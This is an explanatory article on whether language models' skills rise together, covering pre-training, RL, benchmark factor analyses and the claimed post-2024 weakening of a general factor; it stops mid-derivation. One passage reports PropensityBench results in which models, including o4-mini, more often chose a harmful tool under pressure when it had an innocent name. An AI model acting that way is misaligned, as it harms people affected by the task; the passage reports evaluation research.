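# Do a language model's skills rise together? Capability correlation under pre-training and reinforcement learning

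## What it means for skills to be correlated, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The same model can write a program, draft a letter, negotiate a price and explain a chemical reaction. Researchers measure these skills separately with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and have generally found that the scores are correlated across models. A model that scores higher than others at coding usually scores higher at writing too, so a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores between models.

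That pattern emerged when models learned mostly by predicting text. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They use RL heavily on mathematics, code and other tasks whose answers a program can check. It is not obvious that skills will keep rising together under this kind of training.

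Suppose a developer releases a model that is far better at coding than its predecessor, and nobody has yet tested its other skills. If skills rise together closely enough, the coding score carries some information about the model's writing, its negotiating and its ability to help with an attack. Of these, help with a cyberattack seems closest to coding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, observes that systems able to write working code also help to create malware. The other skills have requirements beyond coding, since an attack with a pathogen calls for laboratory knowledge that no programming test measures, and good negotiating depends on reading other people. If the correlation is strong enough to cover even these skills, a regulator could use a general score to decide which models to test first for dangerous capabilities. How much the coding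 score reveals about other skills depends partly on which of several methods the developer used to raise it.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, the first and broadest stage. What goes in is a very large body of text from across the internet. The model reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares this guess with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) to make that token more probable. Over a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … it minimises the cross-entropy loss

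L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to what the writer actually wrote. Every token supplies a correction, whether the passage is a sonnet, a tax ruling or a Python script. Pre-training can therefore reach any skill that leaves traces in text, including skills that nobody at the company had in mind. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and yields what developers call a base model.

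Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps the pre-training loss but changes the text. The model trains on prompts with example answers, written by people or by another model, and learns to predict the next token of each answer. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) groups SFT with pre-training because in both stages the model approximates a fixed dataset that came from somewhere else. SFT teaches skills that someone can demonstrate. It can require little data, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But this kind of copying cannot directly push the frontier forward, because the stronger model must already exist.

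In RL, the model learns from text it writes itself. It answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers don't have to write good answers, only recognise them, which they do in two main ways.

One is a reward model, a second network that has learned from a large set of human preferences to give a score to any whole answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, write the objective for a single prompt x, in essence, as

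maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here y is an answer produced by the model π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The second term measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty discourages the model from producing odd answers that happen to score well. Training uses prompts without reference answers, and the signal is one number for the whole answer. This kind of RL can be applied to any domain the reward model covers, including conversation, style and advice, but the scores can be no better than the preferences used to train the reward model.

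The other is a check by a program, and RL of this kind goes by the name of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On a mathematics problem the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference:

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's answer, so each prompt must come with a reference answer or, for coding problems, software tests. The response may run to thousands of tokens, because models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer. In the simplest form of RLVR, the whole response gets a single pass or fail, so a clumsy proof with the right result scores the same as an elegant one. RLVR directly trains only tasks that a program can grade, so any effect on how well a model writes letters or bargains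 must be indirect.

Developers can choose the prompts and the scorer independently. For instance, they can use a reward model to score answers to competition mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues point out that comparisons between the two kinds of RL usually change both the prompts and the scorer at once, which makes it hard to tell which caused a difference.

The line between verifiable and open-ended tasks is also less sharp than the two formulas suggest. Data companies sell developers "RL environments", which are simulated workplaces where a model practises. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes one that is a clone of PowerPoint with a marking scheme for slide decks. Vendors often hire experts, such as management consultants or professional designers, to write these schemes, because no program can tell by itself whether a slide is good. Such environments extend RL beyond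 mathematics and code, but each one often serves a single domain, so developers buy many of them.

### The shift of effort towards RL

From 2018 to 2023, progress came mainly from more pre-training, which OpenAI scaled up by a factor of about 1,000,000 between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *How Well Does RL Scale* estimates that training the first models to learn long chains of thought through RL cost only about 1.01 times as much as training their base models. Even after OpenAI had released its later reasoning model o3, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as still generally small compared with spending on pre-training.

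By February 2026 at least one company had used more compute for post-training (everything after pre-training) than for pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model made by scaling RL 20 times further on an unchanged pre-trained model. Cursor builds tools for programmers, so it may not be typical of developers who train general-purpose models from scratch, and those developers seldom publish how they divide their compute. The trend toward post-training is clearer than its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and ChinaTalk credits post-training with all of the improvement from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

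The trend may have a technical reason as well as a commercial one. In small-scale experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a given compute budget between pre-training and RL. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because further pre-training brought diminishing returns.

### Correlation across models and transfer within one

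People who say that skills "go together" may mean correlation across models or transfer. Skills are correlated across models when models that score higher on one tend to score higher on another. Measuring this requires a group of models. Transfer happens when training a model on one skill changes another of its skills, and measuring it requires testing the same model before and after the training.

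An invented example with four models shows how far the two can come apart.

| Model | How it came about | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small pre-training run | 40 | 45 |
| B | Medium pre-training run | 60 | 60 |
| C | Large pre-training run | 80 | 75 |
| D | Model C after RL on code | 95 | 75 |

The coding and writing scores of models A, B and C lie exactly on a straight line (writing = 15 + 0.75 × coding), so their correlation is 1. Model D gained 15 points over C in coding, but none of that gain transferred to writing, where its score stayed the same.

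The correlation coefficient barely registers this. To compute it over all four models, take each score's distance from the average for that skill. The products of the paired distances add up to 993.75, the squared distances to 1,718.75 for coding and 618.75 for writing, and

r = 993.75 / √(1,718.75 × 618.75) ≈ 0.96.

Coding and writing scores rise together across A, B and C, but the line through those three models predicts a writing score of about 86 for D, which is 11 points too high. The correlation is still 0.96 because the wide gap between the weakest and strongest base models largely determines it, and one specialist at the top barely changes it. An analyst who saw only that number would conclude that the two skills rise together. For someone judging the newest model, the 11-point error matters more than the correlation.

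Training on one skill can also improve another even when the two are negatively correlated across models. Suppose three base models score 50, 60 and 70 in coding and 70, 60 and 50 in writing, a correlation of −1. If RL on code raises every model's scores in both skills by 10 points, transfer to writing is large and positive, but the correlation is still −1. A correlation describes how models differ from one another. Those differences may have many causes, such as the amount of compute, the quality of the data and the skill of the staff, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

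A high correlation also doesn't mean that skills improve equally. Between A and C, coding rose by 40 points and writing by 30, and the correlation coefficient would still be 1 if they had risen at any other steady rates.

Correlations are still useful for prediction. If a new model was probably trained much like earlier ones, the line through their scores can give a good estimate of its writing score. The estimate goes wrong when the training method changes. If developers from now on released only descendants of C, with coding scores of 85, 90 and 95 and writing stuck at 75, the coding score would give no information about writing within that group, and a correlation across all models, old and new, would be slow to reveal this. To find out whether RL on code helps or harms writing, researchers have to train a model on code with RL and test its writing before and after.

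### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The third part of the opening question, about help with an attack, also involves the distinction between a capability, which is what a model can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) divided safety testing into tests for dangerous capabilities and tests for a model's inclination to use its capabilities for harm.

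Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, more is always better. The chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how steeply the chance climbs. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and from there it only goes up. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, which gives a hill: too little of the tendency hurts, and so does too much. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a timid model and a reckless one both choose badly, even if each can do the sum.

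A model's behaviour can change a lot while its capability stays the same. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful tool that could each complete the same task, then put them under pressure, such as a deadline, while the safe tool kept returning errors. The propensity score measures how often a model picks the harmful tool. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, although the tool's function and the explicit warnings about its consequences stayed the same.

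This matters for correlation mainly because it can distort the measurements. A model that refuses to help with an attack fails the test whether or not it has the skill to help. If developers train their strongest models to refuse more often, the correlation between coding scores and attack scores will fall even if the underlying capabilities remain just as correlated. Persuasion tests have a similar weakness. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, a model with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate may persuade fewer people. The claim that skills rise together is about capabilities, so a test is evidence for or against it only to the extent that the model used its full ability.

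### Two expectations

Researchers disagree about what more RL will do. Some expect skills to keep rising together, because RL on checkable tasks rewards habits that are useful almost everywhere, such as breaking a problem into steps and catching one's own mistakes, and because every model still starts from broad pre-training. Others expect models to become specialists that improve a lot at whatever their developers train them to do and little at anything else. Toby Ord bases this second view on how little information RL supplies per unit of compute.

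The early reasoning models provided some evidence for both views. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI's o1 improved most in domains with verifiable answers, and that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how uneven a model's capabilities are. They express each of the model's scores as a number of standard deviations above or below a human average, and call the spread of those numbers the model's "jaggedness". They suggest that more or different pre-training data may make a model's capabilities more even, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or supervised fine-tuning may make them less even by pushing the model towards specific goals. In their worked example, jaggedness fell from 1.50 for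 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro because visual reasoning caught up with mathematics. The example uses only two tasks, which they chose to illustrate the method. Jaggedness also differs from correlation. If every model were very good at mathematics and poor at visual puzzles, all of them would be jagged, but their scores on the two could still be perfectly correlated.

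## Benchmark statistics: how much one general factor explains

A single correlation coefficient shows how closely scores on two benchmarks go together. Twelve benchmarks form 66 pairs, and a pattern is hard to see in 66 coefficients. Researchers therefore put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and work out how few numbers per model would reproduce most of it. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, one number per model roughly reproduces the table.

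### How the statistics work

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes that number as a weighted sum of a model's scores. The analyst usually first rescales each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. Since each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, K benchmarks have a total variance of K, and a component's share is its variance divided by K.

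Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r. All the tests then get the same weight, 1/√K, and the variance of the weighted sum is

(1/K) × [K + K(K − 1)r] = 1 + (K − 1)r,

because each of the K tests contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. For four tests that correlate at 0.9, this is 3.7/4, or 92.5%. Four uncorrelated tests would still give a first component of 25%, so the lowest share a published result could show is 1/K, not zero. For the same correlation, the share is also higher when there are fewer tests. At r = 0.5, the first component explains 75% of the variance in two tests, 62.5% in four and 51% in forty.

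Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities (the factors), L holds the "loadings", which state how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to a single test, including measurement error. PCA makes no such separation and summarises all the variation, noise included. In the case of equal correlations, a single factor has a loading of √r on every test and explains a share r of the variance, so the four tests above would give 90% instead of 92.5%.

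Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, software estimates all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst specifies in advance which factor each test may depend on, then checks how well that structure fits. One structure used repeatedly for language models is the "bifactor" model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some or all tests also depend on a narrower one.

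Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, because some columns will correlate by chance, especially if the table has few rows. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this by comparing the real table's components with those of many random tables of the same size. A real component counts as signal only if it is larger than its random counterparts.

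### Early studies: three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford University's benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers used the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, to select three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (which includes predicting the next token of ordinary text). The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, about 82% in all, and the researchers concluded that language model capabilities "are not monolithic".

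Their data also contain an early hint that training after pre-training can make abilities diverge. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with language modelling. However, the two lowest language-modelling scores belonged to small InstructGPT models, so a few cases may account for much of the negative correlation. The whole analysis also used a small sample, and its comparative fit index was 0.70, below the 0.90 that psychologists usually want. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three factors.

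A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more models to study. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, they took 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with typically 40 to 50% in people.

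Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that model produced negative variances. A bifactor model with the general factor and one weaker factor, for knowledge and reading combined, fitted acceptably once they allowed three pairs of tests to share extra variation. Part of the contrast with people arises because many of the language model tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so there was little noise to weaken the correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

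The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. A bifactor model would assign much of that overlap to a general factor. The earlier study does differ in having next-token prediction tasks, which the later one did not include. Its correlation between language modelling and reasoning was only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

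### Current estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the correlations between benchmarks in its database. It uses rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the distances between their scores. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73, though Epoch's methods note gives the number of benchmarks as 15. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is only a little higher for pairs from the same category (0.79) than for pairs from different categories (0.68). Some pairs have as few as five models in common, so individual coefficients are rough.

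*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

Numbers like these support giving each model one overall score. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits to each benchmark the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for a capability, but the curve gives the expected score on the whole benchmark instead of the chance of success on one task. Epoch uses whatever results exist to estimate one capability value for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, all at the same time. Results from models that took both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how much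 harder the second is, which puts models that never took the same tests on one scale. A model needs at least four results to get a score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch also computes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Comparing the two scores is a simple way to spot specialists. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

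The ECI assumes a single dimension, so it cannot show on its own that one dimension is enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, reports two checks. First, a model's ECI predicted its scores on individual benchmarks well. Second, Epoch ran a PCA, which makes no assumption about the number of dimensions, on the underlying data. The first component captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight, the weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics).

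The second component was much smaller, and its significance was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a long task by itself: office work in a simulated company (0.42), operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33). It had negative weights on two tests of video and visual understanding (−0.35 and −0.28) and on the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component is uncorrelated with general capability by construction, so it describes how models' capability profiles differ regardless of their overall level. All of these models now have successors, which may differ along other lines.

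### Why the shares differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | Three factors with 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor with 65.6%, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
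| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | PCA | First component with about half, and a borderline second |

These percentages measure different things. Kearns's 72% is a share of the common variance, which excludes variance specific to each test, so it would be lower as a share of the total. Ilić and Gignac's model included a second factor that could account for some of the variance otherwise attributed to the general factor. With 12 tests correlating at 0.73, the formula for equal correlations gives a first principal component that explains about 75% of the variance, compared with the 65.6% they reported for the general factor from the same scores.

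The choice of tests matters more, because one component can explain less when the tests are more varied. On a few dozen benchmarks, a first component that explains half the variance corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5. Yet the median correlation in Epoch's own data is 0.73, and 17 benchmarks all correlated at that level would give a first component that explains about 75%. The correlation data cover a smaller set of benchmarks, only those with enough models in common, while the PCA also included video questions, computer use and games.

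Missing data complicate the comparison further. No one has run every model on every benchmark, so Epoch filled each gap in its PCA with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. These estimates can't show where a model differs from similar ones, so they would hide specialists and strengthen the general component. Inaccurate estimates would also add noise, which would weaken it. It is not clear which effect is larger.

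The correlations also depend on the sample of models. Wide differences in overall level raise every correlation, as the invented example of models A to D showed, and models released years apart tend to rank in the same order on almost any test. On public leaderboards, much of the difference in level comes from size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network). Kearns worked with 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicts.

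Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but his results support only the weaker claim that size explains part of it. When his model included size and put the scores on a logistic scale, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But it split in almost the same way when he changed the scale and left size out, so the change of scale seems to account for most of the split. His model also predicted scores on unseen subtasks with less error than a PCA-based method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The remaining correlation of 0.48 must come from something other than size, such as better data or training, which would also raise many skills at once.

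### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, so everything improves together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

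Both worlds produce the same table of scores. Write a model's score on test j as

x_j = λ_j f + e_j.

In the deep world f is the model's ability, while in the contingent world it could be the total effort behind the model, including money, data and staff, with λ_j as the amount that effort raises skill j. The equation is the same in both worlds. If a rich developer works on every skill, its models will beat a poor developer's on every test. Correlation across models can then be high, and a factor analysis will find a strong general factor, even if there is no transfer between skills.

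AI history has examples of both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict text from the web, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics, as they should have if progress in one meant progress in the other. But the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and a mostly deep world could still have small differences between developers. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as RL environments for single industries. A developer would have little reason to pay for a simulated PowerPoint if programming skill carried over to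 making slides. Still, a developer might buy such environments for the last few points of quality, even if most of the improvement carries over from other training.

A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the general component, developers' paid work on that skill could not be the reason. Outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure that a benchmark qualifies. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the selection of benchmarks.

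Haznitrama and colleagues ran something fairly close to such a test. They adapted three instruments from neuropsychology: Raven's matrices, in which the subject completes a pattern; a search for hidden tokens that requires keeping track of past moves; and a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, much as we would expect in the deep world. The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the same average at only 0.09. With ten models or fewer, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is weak evidence on its own, though it agrees with Epoch's second component, in which visual tests also differed from the rest. The models could also have been trained on these tasks, since Raven's matrices are among the best-known puzzles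 in psychology.

Experiments that train a model on one skill and test its others avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides which skill to train. In a contingent world, where skills rise together because developers work on many of them, a general score would indicate how well a model can help with an attack only if developers kept working on skills close to those the attack requires. Epoch expects capabilities to keep improving broadly in that world too, as long as growth and investment fund the work, but with little help from generalisation.

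### Whether the tests measure what their names claim

All of this assumes that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics. Psychologists call this property "construct validity" and check it in two ways. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with geography trivia as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores give no reason to speak of a mathematical ability.

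Language model benchmarks do well on the first check but poorly on the second. Epoch's medians of 0.79 and 0.68 differ by only 0.11. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a test they classed as reasoning correlated at 0.95 with one they classed as reading, while two short tests from the same pool of elementary mathematics questions correlated at 0.35. Noise in the short tests explains part of that gap, but a researcher could not have guessed the labels from the correlations alone.

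Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed single test items from six benchmarks across more than 4,000 open models. They compared six possible structures and chose a bifactor model, with a strong general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. When they randomly shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so benchmark names are a poor guide to which items belong together. Correcting for these problems changed the rankings most at the top. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place.

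The same study shows that a strong general factor can coexist with skills that move in opposite directions. Models that the leaderboard listed as using a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. They scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The IFEval difference was much more stable across resampled sets of items, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for the MuSR difference. Hardy and colleagues suggest a trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning. The models also differ in many other ways, so the tuning may not be the cause.

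The ADeLe Team, whose members promote a rival method of evaluation, raises a broader objection. In a 2026 essay, they argue that factor analysis suits people better than AI systems because the human population changes slowly. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, does not vary between models and so cannot appear as a factor. A share of 75% describes how one set of models differ from each other, not how much they can do, and the next generation may differ in other ways. The team makes a related complaint that the ECI's scale shifts when the models and benchmarks in the data change. Epoch acknowledges that scores can move slightly when new results arrive.

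The team also argues that models can't have both one to three underlying capabilities and jagged abilities. This point is weaker, because unevenness that all models share does not lower the correlations between their scores.

As an alternative, the team defines 18 abilities in advance and uses written rubrics to rate how much of each a question demands. In nine of the 14 benchmarks they rated, none of the abilities the designers claimed to test matched what the questions required, though this result depends on the team's own rubrics. The team also used the ratings to build capability profiles of models, which predicted fairly well which questions from unfamiliar tasks a model would get right. The newest of the 15 models they tested were OpenAI's o1 and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

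### The skills missing from the table

Few of these sets of tests include writing, and none of the studies reports a test of negotiation. Burnell and colleagues note that HELM did not cover the abilities needed to write poems or novels. Its closest task was summarising news articles. Ilić and Gignac have a "reading/writing" category, but its three tests are multiple-choice questions about history passages and ambiguous sentences. Kearns's subtasks are also all multiple choice. The twelve benchmarks with most of the weight in Epoch's first component include tests of science, mathematics, programming and games, but none is devoted to writing or negotiation.

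One reason is that the ECI requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out benchmarks that rate models from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. People often judge prose by comparing two answers and picking the better one, so this rule tends to exclude tests of writing.

The gap matters more because a high general share does not guarantee that an untested skill correlates with the rest. If 12 tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first component explains 75% of the variance. Adding a writing test that correlates with none of them lowers that share only to 69%. The writing test forms its own component with a variance of exactly 1. Parallel analysis would discard that component as noise, because the second-largest component of a typical random table has a larger variance.

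## Benchmark statistics over time: whether the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived

The studies described so far pooled models of different ages, which could hide a drop in the correlation between skills after developers turned to RL. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) instead compares models grouped by release date, and concludes that the general factor peaked in 2023–24 and has since declined. Its latest group starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained with RL to write long chains of thought ("reasoning models").

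### The reported decline

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, gathered published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025. He reports that 42% of the cells in the table are filled, although his count of 246 out of 546 comes to 45%. His comparison over time requires models with a score on every test it includes, and 22 models had scores on all four older benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short Python functions).

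| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all skills rose together until early 2024 because every laboratory improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data. Laboratories then began to specialise through fine-tuning for code, tool use and long chains of reasoning. He sees a second dimension in the latest group of models, which separates those that search deeply from those that recall broadly.

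A revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites the fall from 92% to 64% as evidence that scaling has produced "increasing specialization, not increasing generality", but does not mention in that passage how few models the 64% is based on.

### How much four models can show

With four models, three components always account for all the variation, so the first explains at least a third of it even if the scores are random. In practice, random scores give a much larger share. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, one random table in twenty with seven models and four tests had a first component of 64% or more, and tables with fewer models would reach that share more often. The newest group's 64% is therefore too uncertain to show that the group has a general factor, let alone a weaker one than before.

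The correlations are just as imprecise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests in a sample of four is compatible with true values from about −0.9 to 0.98, a range that includes the 0.90 of the earlier group. Krakauer calls conclusions from the present data provisional and says that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last group. That group includes the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, but also DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model.

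The evidence for a fall is better when he adds GPQA Diamond as a fifth test. The first component then explains 92% of the variance for seven models from the 2023–24 period and 77% for seven from April to September 2024. The general factor clearly exceeds chance in both groups. Reasoning models can't have caused this decline, because the second group ends as the first of them appear. There may also have been no real decline. The two shares correspond to typical correlations between tests of about 0.90 and 0.71, and with seven models in each group, that difference is less than one standard error for any one pair of tests.

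Krakauer also repeated the analysis while adding models one at a time in order of release. On the four older tests, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. A change-point test on this sequence found a break in early 2024, again before o1, but he warns that the test doesn't account for successive steps sharing all but one of their models. The high final figure gives no sign of weaker correlations among the newest models, but it doesn't rule them out, because the older models remain in the sample.

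Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-test sample changes the weights in the first component, turning its direction by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer suggests that general ability now means something different because models hand procedural work to tools. But the change is small, since the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. He also found that dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees, more than dropping any other model does, so the rotation largely reflects one model's unusual scores.

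### The clusters beneath the general factor

Krakauer subtracted the first component, which represents the general factor, from the scores of the 19 models that had results on all five tests, then correlated what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). He calls the first cluster "reasoning" and the second "execution". MMLU belonged to neither. Correlations between the two clusters were strongly negative, for example −0.80 for GSM8K with GPQA Diamond. He interprets these as trade-offs in which a model gains one kind of skill at the expense of the other.

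Most of the negative sign comes from the arithmetic. Subtracting the first component leaves residuals whose weighted sum is zero for every model. Here the weights are almost equal, so each model's residuals e₁, …, e_K simply add up to about zero. If they all have the same variance s² and an average correlation r̄, then

0 = Var(e₁ + … + e_K) = Ks² + K(K − 1)r̄s², so r̄ = −1/(K − 1).

For five tests that is −0.25, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24. Tests with no trade-offs would have given nearly the same average.

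The arithmetic doesn't determine which tests cluster together, so the clusters could still be meaningful, but they could also reflect differences in difficulty. Scores on the easier tests, GSM8K and HumanEval, climbed early and then flattened, while scores on the harder ones, MATH and GPQA Diamond, climbed later. A single steadily rising ability would produce curves of both shapes. Because PCA fits straight lines, the two easy tests would then deviate from those lines in one direction and the two hard tests in the other.

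The clusters appeared before reasoning models did. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the March 2023 to March 2024 group and fell to 0.13 in the next group. Parallel analysis does not support a second component in any sample large enough to test.

### Why a narrow sample lowers correlations

Suppose a university admits only applicants with high entrance exam scores, then checks how well the exam predicts grades. The correlation among admitted students will be modest, because their exam scores are all similar and other influences on grades stand out more. Psychologists call this range restriction. The same exam might predict grades very well among all applicants.

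The size of the effect follows from a straight-line relation. Rescale two tests so that both have a standard deviation of 1 among the old models, and write the second score as

y = rx + e,

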